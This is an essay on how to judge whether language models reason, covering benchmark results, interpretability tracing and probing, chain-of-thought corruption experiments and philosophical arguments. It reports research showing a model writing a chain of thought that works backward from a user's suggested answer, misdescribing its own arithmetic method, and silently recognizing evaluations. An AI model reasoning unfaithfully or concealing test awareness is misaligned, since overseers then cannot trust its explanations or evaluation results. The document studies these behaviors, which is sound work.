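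Some failures have lasted through several generations of models. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, once tried to hand over his own work to AI, and it failed every task. His colleagues later built a wider set of tasks from their regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available credit on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up from November 2026, Hong tested six models, including the successors to both, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The partial scores suggest a good deal of progress since Ho's first attempt, which a record of only passes and failures would not show.

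## Evidence from inside the network

A right or wrong answer often has more than one possible explanation. A model that correctly names the creator of Kevin's favorite programming language may have combined two facts or remembered a sentence that already combined them. If a model fails, it may have no method, or something else may be disrupting the one it has. Researchers can sometimes tell which by studying what the network computes as it answers. In the small network that learned modular addition, they found a general method forming thousands of training passes before the network could answer new questions. The same kind of study can reveal a shortcut behind a correct answer.

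### Reading, altering and tracing activations

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the parameters, activations depend on the text, so they contain what the network has computed so far.

The simplest way to study activations is probing. Researchers record a network's activations on many questions and train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact from them, such as whether a running total is even. If the probe does well on new questions, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to read, but the network may not be using it.

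Researchers test whether a network uses an intermediate result by altering the activations that represent it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. For example, if a network keeps a running total and only additions remain, changing that total from 12 to 13 should raise the final answer by one.

Tracing is more ambitious, because it looks for all the main components that contribute to an answer. Single neurons are hard to use for this, since one neuron may respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute contains 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at once. Many respond to a recognizable idea, such as Texas, and the researchers labeled them by looking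 at the passages that activate them. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer, and diagrammed these influences for a single prompt. The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude, which the researchers tested by altering the same features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote the word "Austin".

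The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give words that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

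The last result is the most informative because the model named the capital of California even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. It must have been using the state as an intermediate step, since a model that had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin would not have given that answer. The rest of its method also worked for a different state.

The diagram also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Claude was therefore combining two facts and using a shortcut at the same time, which no one could have learned from its score on the question. How much it relies on each may vary from question to question, and this was a single prompt about very familiar facts.

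Lindsey and colleagues also found that two models differed in a way that tests in one language would miss. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and measured how many active features the versions shared. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku, especially between languages with different alphabets. A comparison of two models is weak evidence about the effect of size, but the result fits the idea that more capable models represent concepts in ways that depend less on wording.

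### How a model adds, and how it explains its adding

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 36 + 59, and the tracing showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a feature that works like an entry in an addition table and indicates a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

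The model has memorized part of this, just as people memorize sums of single digits, but it has not simply memorized the answer to 36 + 59. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no addition problem. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the end of a period of about 39 minutes that had started at minute 6. In a list of academic citations, it was active before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model therefore used the same piece of arithmetic for different purposes, which is good evidence of a general procedure.

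When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the tracing showed no sign of it. When the researchers traced the answer again with the longer prompt, they found the same two parallel calculations as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

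A tester who asks a model to explain its method may learn only what such explanations usually look like. The model may correctly explain a method it didn't use, or solve the problem with a working method that it explains poorly.

### Hidden steps in school mathematics

Tracing starts with a finished commercial model whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. In an earlier study in the *Physics of Language Models* series (July 2024), Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu and colleagues instead trained small networks from scratch, using only artificial school mathematics problems. Their main network used the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and roughly 100 million parameters.

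The problems described quantities that depended on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. To keep the arithmetic easy, every result was a remainder after division by 23. The harder set had more than 90 trillion possible solution patterns, far too many to memorize, and the patterns in the test did not appear in training. The network solved 99% of problems similar to those in its training data. After training on solutions with up to 21 operations, it also solved many problems that required more, including some that required 32.

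The network almost never calculated anything it did not need. Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, and ignores E. To write such a solution in one go, the network has to identify the necessary quantities before it begins.

Ye and colleagues used probes to look for this plan. At the end of the question, before the network had written anything, a probe identified which quantities were necessary with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on those with 23. Probes on a network with random parameters did much worse, so the probe had not simply learned to solve the problems itself. The network had therefore selected its steps before writing the first one, and the written solution was only part of its computation.

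The probes also helped explain failures. When the researchers replaced the final question with a different one, the network began to include some unnecessary quantities. On the largest of these problems, the probe had already classified about three quarters of those quantities as necessary. In roughly 40% to 60% of wrong solutions, the first mistaken step was one that the probe had wrongly classified as needed and ready to calculate. Many of the mistakes therefore did not come from random token sampling, and a second attempt would probably have repeated them. They are closer to the persistent errors in Checker Jumping than to the scattered ones in Tower of Hanoi.

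The number of parameters did not reliably predict which networks could solve long problems. A network with 16 narrow layers did better than one with 4 wide layers and about twice as many parameters. This makes sense if the network has to plan without writing out its steps, because each layer allows one more calculation to build on the last. A researcher who tested only the wide network might have wrongly concluded that the task needed more parameters rather than more layers.

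The evidence that the network used its plan is weaker than the evidence from the Dallas example, because the researchers only read the activations and did not alter them. This matters because the probes could also detect how two quantities depended on each other when the answer required neither of them, so the network contained information it did not need for the problem. The match between what the probes detected and the network's mistakes is better evidence that it relied on the plan, but it is still a correlation. The researchers did not claim that their findings apply directly to large models such as GPT-4.

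### Whether the written steps do the work

A chain of thought is easier to study than activations because anyone can read it, but it may not be a true account of how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could write similar-looking chains of thought whether or not it had done the calculation they described. They gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the tracing showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written steps led to those instead. When the problem required the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it wrote 8 whatever answer the user had suggested.

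Such cases are central to a dispute that John Pavlus describes in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The essay defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Critics such as a group of Apple researchers have called the models' thinking an illusion. The evidence on the other side includes the gold medals that reasoning models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which even Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis acknowledged as exceptional. A correct final answer does not establish that the steps before it were connected, but researchers can test this by changing a step and seeing what happens to the rest.

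Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, did this with 13 models on school mathematics problems. They gave each model the first steps of a solution and asked it to finish. In one version the steps were correct, and in the other one of them contained a wrong calculation, such as 42 + 14 = 54. There were 100 problems, and these are some of the results:

| Model | Parameters | Right answers after correct steps | Right answers after a wrong calculation |
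|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 99% | 96% |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 97% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not published | 98% | 99% |

Small models that could finish a correct solution often failed when the solution contained an error, while most large models recovered. The three Mistral models make the fairest comparison, and they show the same trend. Size is not the only factor, though, since Llama 4 Scout lost less accuracy than the much larger Mistral Large, and the models also differed in training.

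Other changes lowered accuracy less. The average drop was 18 points after a wrong calculation, about 9 when a step switched to different units, about 3 when the text falsely attributed a wrong sum to the problem's author, about 2 when steps were missing, and less than 1 when the text contained irrelevant remarks. Model size had much less effect on these smaller drops than on the drop from wrong calculations. The drop for units is partly due to scoring. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for answering 9,600 seconds to a question about minutes, although that equals the correct answer of 160 minutes.

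The researchers supplied the steps in this experiment, so a model might have treated them as instructions. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, avoided this by altering each model's own chain of thought. They tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems. They cut each chain off at one of five points, made one of seven changes there and had the model generate eight separate continuations. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

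The models recovered from most changes nearly every time. The smallest did worst, and changes near the start of a chain did more harm than later ones. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery, a model with 14 billion parameters wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. These models were far better at recovering than the small models in the other experiment, probably because they were trained for reasoning. The test was also fairly easy for them, since the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved.

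### What recovery and failure imply

When a model carries a wrong number from the written text into its answer, the text is clearly affecting the result. GPT-4o-mini was given a step in which Mark had 54 buttons instead of 56, took away half and answered 27. It did the remaining arithmetic correctly but did not check the step. Because the model relied partly on the text, it was vulnerable to errors in it.

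Recovery is harder to interpret. The model may have worked out the answer internally, so that the written steps made no difference, or it may have detected the error and redone the calculation in writing, so that the text mattered a great deal. In one problem, a wrong step gave 40 − 7 = 89. Google's Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, wrote the correct 33 and continued from there. Mistral Large also wrote 33 but never identified the mistake. Both models redid the step in writing, so their success doesn't show that they could have solved the problem without it.

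The length of the chains also suggests that models recover partly by writing more. In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, the smallest model's chains became more than seven times as long after a Wikipedia passage, and the 14-billion-parameter model's chains grew by 54%. To separate the two explanations, a tester could require an answer immediately after the wrong step. If the model still answered correctly, it could not have relied on repeating the calculation in writing.

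Even the style of the text affected accuracy. Having another model paraphrase the chain so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although the paraphrase was meant to preserve the meaning. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains expressed doubt, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but their results from adding the word "Wait" support this only in part. On logic problems, adding it raised the recovery rate by as much as 20.5 points after the opening of an unrelated chain, but by less than one point after a wrong step.

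The text of a chain of thought contributes to the answer, but what a model can do with it depends mostly on the model's own ability. Researchers had one model take over another's chain about a third of the way through. The smallest model recovered on 65.3% of problems when continuing its own chain and on 67.1% when continuing one by QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% when it took over from the smallest model.

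Corrupting a model's written reasoning may become a less informative test as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If such a model recovers from a corrupted step, it is more likely that the model never needed the step.

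### What a search of the network can miss

Researchers can also miss a mechanism when they look inside a network, so failing to find one doesn't show that the network lacks it. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one poem, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended with that word, and altering them changed the ending. But the researchers found such planning in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the substitute model used to study it may have had no features for the planned words.

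Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in the successful cases, the diagrams captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also cannot explain why the network moves information from one word to another, because the substitute model copies that part from the original. The examples are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but they don't show how common those mechanisms are.

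Newer tools are easier to use but can also miss steps in a model's reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that lists the words a model is ready to output at any point, including words it never outputs. Three months later, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) described an improved version that finds intermediate steps more reliably. Someone who found no intermediate step with the first version might have wrongly concluded that there was none.

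A tool can also produce a convincing but wrong description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers used other methods to check their main findings, including evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes recognized a test without saying so.

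Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model works. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that networks looked more tangled than they are because the tools for studying them were weak. One famous neuron in an image model responded to two seemingly unrelated things, cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that both share.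 Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and researchers who understood single neurons would still need to work out how they combine to produce an answer.

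## Whether the evidence supports saying that a model reasons

People who agree about what a model did in every experiment can still disagree about whether it reasons, because they differ on what counts as evidence. Some philosophers discount a model's failures, while some linguists and psychologists discount its successes. Others want to know how the model reached its answer, and they disagree about whether its method has to resemble a human one.

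### Discounting failures

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that critics commit the "Performance–Existence Fallacy" when they infer from ChatGPT's mistakes that it has no mental capacities. Children make up facts, walk away in the middle of a conversation and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, yet nobody doubts that they think. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect recall who conclude that people have no minds because people can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

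Cappelen and Dever argue from ordinary observation. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and gets a sensible answer, that is evidence that it understood the question. Critics point to its failures on other tasks, but Cappelen and Dever reply that people fail in similar ways and still have minds, so such failures can't cancel the original evidence. They accept that there is probably some minimum standard, just as a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is not of Olympic caliber, but they insist that a typical eight-year-old must be able to meet it.

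Critics could reply that models make too many errors. GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but reversed questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. Cappelen and Dever respond that people also recall some facts better in one direction. They add that a failure rate depends on the choice of tasks, since an eight-year-old will do very well at planning how to eat a candy bar, while the best human planner will fail at a problem that takes longer than a lifetime to read.

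Another reply is that the models' errors are too wild. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis has made a small mistake, but someone who says "grilled cheese sandwiches" probably didn't understand the question. Cappelen and Dever argue that a wild answer is weaker evidence that a model didn't understand once there is another explanation for it. They changed a well-known puzzle in which a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river, one at a time. In their version the boat could hold everything, but ChatGPT still gave the old solution. When they told it to read carefully and not assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat. They compare its first answer to the mistake of a student who reads too fast.

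Finally, a model may make errors on problems that should be easy. Cappelen and Dever compare these errors to visual illusions. People see a hollow mask as an ordinary face because human vision developed in a world where most objects bulge outward, but nobody concludes from this that people can't see. A model's training may likewise have prepared it for conditions that differ from the ones people find normal.

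The comparison with children is a good argument against the claim that a system that makes mistakes has no mind, but it is weaker when the question is about a particular ability. A child who gets 50 long-division problems wrong still has a mind, but the errors are strong evidence that the child can't do long division. Asking whether a model can reason is more like asking whether the child can do long division than asking whether the child has a mind.

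There is also much more evidence about children from other sources. Suppose a failure is ten times as likely without an ability as with it. By the formula given earlier, one failure lowers the probability that the ability is present from 99.9% to 99.0%, or from 50% to 9.1%. A child's odd answer hardly matters because everyone was already nearly certain that children think. For a language model, the starting probability is part of the disagreement.

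Cappelen and Dever also rely on successes. If a sensible answer is evidence that ChatGPT understands, then a pattern of senseless answers to similar questions must be evidence that it doesn't. They concede this in their own minimum standard, and they say that not every failure can be dismissed as abnormal. They can fairly claim that one error proves little, and that even a pattern of errors may have an explanation that is compatible with ChatGPT having the ability.

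Explanations of why a model failed also need testing. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an early version of ChatGPT did badly at stacking blocks because it lost track of where the blocks were, not because it couldn't plan. But poor memory alone can't explain why GPT-4 did far worse on block problems when the words in them were disguised, because the disguise doesn't change how many blocks there are to remember.

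Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, defend the narrower claim that an incorrect inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a bad deduction in a student's homework still concludes that the student reasoned, though badly. Gottlieb and colleagues are answering two other philosophers, Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that language models don't think because anything that thinks must usually draw correct inferences, and language models would not.

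A wrong answer can come from inference or from a guess, and the kind of error helps to tell which. When GPT-4 could use code on letter-string analogies, nearly half of its errors followed a valid rule other than the intended one. A system that was only guessing would rarely make such errors.

### Discounting successes

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn what the text means. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) quotes their argument at length. They note that people are quick to see minds in machines. In the 1960s, users grew attached to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, so the impression that a machine understands is poor evidence that it does. They then argue that words get their meaning from a connection to the world outside language, which they call grounding. In their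 view, a model trained only on text has only the form of the words, so it can't learn this connection, however fluent it becomes.

Bender and Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that eavesdrops on messages between two people and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk, which mostly has to be friendly and coherent. It struggles when the other person writes about something new, such as a coconut catapult or a bear attack.

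Gary Marcus made a related argument in 2018 about a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout. He disputed admirers' claim that it had realized that digging a tunnel through a wall of bricks was the best strategy. He argued that it had no idea what a tunnel or a wall was and had learned only "specific contingencies for particular scenarios". His evidence was that small changes to such games made programs like it fail. He blamed this on the lack of an internal format for representing structure, such as one clause inside another.

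Rushing finds the same rule of evidence in both arguments and calls it the overattribution heuristic. Behavior is no evidence of a mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as grounding or the right internal format. A cruder rule, on which successes never count and failures always do, would be inconsistent for the reason given earlier, so Rushing states the more careful rule as four conditions:

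1. Taken alone, a pass makes no difference: P(ability | pass) = P(ability).
2. In systems with the theoretical feature, a pass makes the ability more likely: P(ability | pass, feature) > P(ability | feature).
3. In systems without the feature, a failure makes the ability less likely: P(ability | fail, no feature) < P(ability | no feature).
4. In systems that pass, the feature makes the ability more likely: P(ability | pass, feature) > P(ability | pass).

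Rushing proves that anyone who accepts all four claims must also accept that a system that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. For example, a trash can that gives no answer to a question would be more likely to have grounded language than a student who answers it.

A made-up example with 200 systems shows why:

| | With the feature | Without the feature | Total with the ability |
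|---|---|---|---|
| 100 systems that pass | 20, of which 18 have the ability | 80, of which 32 have the ability | 50 |
| 100 systems that fail | 60, of which 42 have the ability | 40, of which 8 have the ability | 50 |

Among systems with the feature, 90% of those that pass have the ability, compared with 70% of those that fail. Among systems without it, the figures are 40% and 20%. The systems that pass therefore have the ability more often in both groups, but the first condition requires the overall percentages to be equal. This is possible only if a smaller share of the systems that pass have the feature. In the example, 20% of them have it, compared with 60% of those that fail. Any other numbers that met the four conditions would give the same result.

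The conclusion is absurd given the critics' own beliefs. They think that grounding helps produce understanding and that understanding helps produce good answers. If so, good answers must be some evidence of both understanding and grounding.

Bender and Koller might reject the third condition, because on a strict reading of their view nothing without grounding can understand language, whether it passes or fails. Rejecting it doesn't avoid the problem. Only systems with the feature would then have the ability, and among those systems the ability would still be more common in the ones that pass. For the totals to be equal, the feature would again have to be less common among systems that pass.

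The proof can't persuade someone who is certain that reasoning requires grounding and that a model lacks it, and neither can any test result. This position is consistent, but it makes a model's failures as irrelevant as its successes, so its defenders can't cite those failures as evidence. The position also depends on the premise that training on text can't provide grounding, which doesn't cover the many recent models that also learn from images.

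A milder rule treats success as very weak evidence instead of none. Rushing argues that this leads to a dilemma. If a pass raises the probability that a system has the ability by a small amount ε, then the difference in that probability between systems that pass and systems that fail is ε/P(fail). If the difference is tiny, Rushing thinks the absurd conclusion returns in most cases. If it isn't, P(fail) must be close to zero, so people would have to expect nearly every system to pass.

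The dilemma is weaker than the proof. Suppose that 2% of the systems that pass have the feature, compared with 1% of those that fail. Suppose also that among systems with the feature, 90% of those that pass and 30% of those that fail have the ability, and that hardly any systems without the feature have it. Then about 1.8% of the systems that pass have the ability, compared with 0.3% of those that fail. Passing is evidence of the feature, as it should be, but a person can still reasonably doubt that a system that passes has the ability.

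A cautious skeptic can therefore remain unconvinced after a success. The test is still informative, because in this example a system that passes is six times as likely to have the ability as one that fails. The skeptic's doubt comes from the low starting probability, and a series of varied successes should reduce that doubt.

Rushing recommends asking how likely the observed behavior is under each theory of cognition, and becoming less confident in theories that make it very unlikely. This matters in practice because evaluators such as METR test whether models can deceive people or copy themselves to other computers, and if successes didn't count as evidence, no result could be cause for alarm.

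### Requiring a human method

Millière and Rathkopf make a different argument against the same imbalance. Psychologists who study people infer competence from good performance and a lack of competence from bad performance. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers draw only the negative conclusion about language models. They suspect that researchers are overcorrecting for the tendency to treat machines as human.

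Their remedy is to look for factors other than a lack of competence that might explain a failure, and to study the network as well as its answers. If researchers find that the network uses a general method, they should count it as competent even if no person uses that method.

Some researchers would refuse this last step. They assume that if a model's strategy differs substantially from the human one, its solution isn't general, however well it performs. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism and sum it up in the slogan "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds." They give the example of linguists in Chomsky's tradition, many of whom would deny that models have any real competence in syntax because models are statistical systems trained to predict words, even though they can match people's judgments about which sentences are grammatical. Millière and Rathkopf answer that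 a growing body of research has found representations of sentence structure inside the networks.

Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add using the method that schools teach, but part of its own method also works outside addition problems. Someone who said that it can't add because it doesn't carry the one would be making the mistake that Millière and Rathkopf describe. It would be fairer to ask how large the numbers can get before its method fails.

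People are the only undisputed examples of thinkers who use language, and models learn from what people write, so one might argue that human thought is the natural standard. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they want to use those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. They also don't consider what a system is made of, because a definition of competence that required a biological brain would decide the question before any experiment.

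Researchers who study a large network acknowledge that they can identify a feature or circuit that contributes little to what the network does, and that they may read human ideas into it.

A more serious difficulty is their requirement that test conditions be fair, meaning that the mechanisms behind a competence can work without interference from auxiliary factors. A defender of a model can then blame each failure on a different auxiliary factor, such as wording, counting, or the length of the answer. A critic can instead treat every difficulty as part of the ability. The definition is also close to circular, since nobody can know that something blocked a mechanism without knowing that the mechanism was there.

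Evidence from inside the network can show whether a model has an ability that a test missed, as it did for the small network that learned modular addition. No such evidence exists for most failures of large models. In those cases, testers can guard against circular reasoning by choosing the test conditions before they see the results and by checking that a model without the ability still fails under them. They should also examine successes as strictly as failures. If they excuse a failure because the question was confusing, they should discount a success when the prompt contained a hint.

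### The same answers from different processes

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers count only failures. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the opposite habit among scientists who use artificial networks as models of the brain. When a network's output matches data from people, these scientists tend to conclude that it does what people do. When a network labels a panda a gibbon because of a change to the image too slight for people to notice, they usually say that it needs different training or an extra mechanism, rather than concluding that it is unlike a brain.

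Guest and Martin break the argument from matching data into steps: if a network does what people do, its output will match human data; its output does match; therefore, it does what people do. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because something else could have produced the match. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

Two mantelpiece clocks can look identical and always show the same time even though one contains gears and the other a microchip. A person can learn the time from either clock but can't learn how one works by opening the other. Very different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

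A match between a model's answers and a person's doesn't prove that both used the same process, but it can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how many other processes would have given the same result. Nearly any method of addition gives 95 for 36 + 59, so a correct sum is no reason to think that a model adds as people do. An unusual pattern of errors is better evidence because fewer processes would produce it.

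In the clock example, the digital clock works differently from the clockwork one but still tells the time. Guest and Martin's warning therefore applies to the claim that a model reasons as people do, not to the claim that it reasons. They are closer to Millière and Rathkopf on this point than the two complaints suggest, since both pairs accept that very different processes can produce the same result.

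### Two ways to explain success away

Someone who denies that a model reasons still has to explain why it so often gets the right answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common explanations. One is that the model's success is fragile and therefore superficial, and the other is that its training or mechanics account for the success.

Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the argument from fragility with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will suspect that the student memorized the answers, because memorization now explains the good scores better than an understanding of arithmetic does. They accept this kind of argument but point out that it works only if the failures have no better explanation. For example, models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry",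 but a model may receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the mistake to a problem with eyesight.

They also point to mistakes that people predictably make. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. Language models made a similar mistake with variants of an old riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave the same answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man.

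The comparison shows that a thinker can make such mistakes, but not that models and people make them for the same reason. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people may be less prone to this version of the riddle. They grant that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence against an ability. They think the hard cases in practice are models that make strange mistakes on some tasks and match or beat people on others. How much the mistakes matter depends on how narrowly one defines the ability. For instance, people feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether something that never felt this discomfort could have beliefs.

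The alternative explanation is usually that a model "just" predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues say this succeeds only if it can't be true alongside the explanation that the model reasons, and if it is the better explanation. They doubt that the two explanations conflict. Completing "Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a token-prediction task and a logic problem. Similarly, an account of a person's neurons doesn't show that the person wasn't thinking. They also doubt that next-token prediction is the better explanation, because it is compatible with anything a model might write and so doesn't help predict which problems the model will get right.

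If a model only matches surface patterns, it should do much worse when a problem's wording changes but its logic doesn't. This explanation fits some models better than others. It explains GPT-4's results on block problems well, since GPT-4 did badly when they were disguised, but it is a poor explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved nearly as many planning problems in disguise as in their ordinary wording.

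Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes a more technical version of the "just predicts" argument. A language model computes probabilities for the next token from a text of limited length, so it is a Markov process, meaning that its next state depends only on its current one. Training fits the model to its data without requiring it to obey logic. Højer concludes that output that looks like reasoning reflects regularities in the data, not logical inference.

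Højer is right that this kind of training doesn't guarantee logical consistency, but the mathematical description doesn't rule out reasoning. Any program that runs in a fixed amount of memory also moves through a finite number of states, each determined by the one before. Conventional planning programs do this, and their plans are guaranteed to be valid. Whether a model reasons depends on which function it has learned, and only experiments can determine that.

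Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. On this view, people can attribute beliefs and desires to language models in a lean sense, as internal states that have content and play the right causal role, unless evidence defeats the attribution. They urge more caution about consciousness and place rational deliberation among the more demanding capacities, so even they do not argue that models reason in every sense.

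### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

Asking both sides of a dispute to predict the next result can show whether they disagree about facts. If they expect different results, an experiment can help decide between them. If they expect the same results on every possible test and still disagree about whether the model reasons, they disagree about what "reasons" means.

In the least demanding sense, a model reasons if it reaches correct conclusions on new problems. Rothschild (2024) uses a similar standard in *Language and Thought*. He asks whether a system regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects that people reason about, without relying only on memorization. He concluded that the best language models of 2024 did so, and in 2026 he added that later reasoning models support his case. He argues that even a model that repeats a passage from its training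 data has to solve a hard problem in choosing the right passage. If choosing the right passage counts as reasoning, a good search engine might also reason, so new answers are better evidence.

Models have since given many proofs, including the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the proof checker Lean verified. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) objects that "sporadic outperformance is not proof of genuine reasoning ability" and is often a sign that a model has fitted common patterns too closely. That can explain a high score on familiar questions, but not how a model found a new proof. In this sense, some language models clearly reason. The remaining questions are factual ones about which models do so, on which problems and how often. Someone who accepts the proof and still denies that any model reasons must mean something stronger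 by "reasons".

A stricter sense of reasoning requires a model to apply a rule whatever the wording or size of the problem, and not to apply it where it is irrelevant. Højer proposes two measures that fit this sense well. The first is how much the model's probabilities change when someone rewrites a text without changing its logic, and the second is how far below one the model's probability for a conclusion is when a logical rule leads to it. A perfect reasoner would score zero on both. The second measure works only for questions with one right answer, since several conclusions can follow from the same facts and they can't all have a probability close to one.

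No model has scored zero on every test. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at ordering lines of up to 1,024 people but less accurate with 2,048, especially in the reworded versions. How often it fails and why its accuracy drops are both empirical questions.

How low a model's error rate must be for it to count as following the rule is a matter of definition. Jiang and Zhai allow no errors, while Cappelen and Dever would accept the performance of an eight-year-old. The two pairs could agree on every figure and forecast for GPT-5.4 and still describe it differently. The choice of standard need not be arbitrary, because someone who relies on a model to check a contract has reason to be stricter than someone who uses it to suggest ideas. For Højer, even an excellent score would show only that a model's output is stable, so no test of behavior could satisfy him, and he is using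 "reasoning" in a more demanding sense.

In one sense of the word, a model reasons only if the steps inside the network correspond to an inference. Whether they do is partly a factual question, and researchers can sometimes tell whether a model used a particular step. Tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as a step in getting from Dallas to Austin, but that it had not done the cosine calculation it wrote out.

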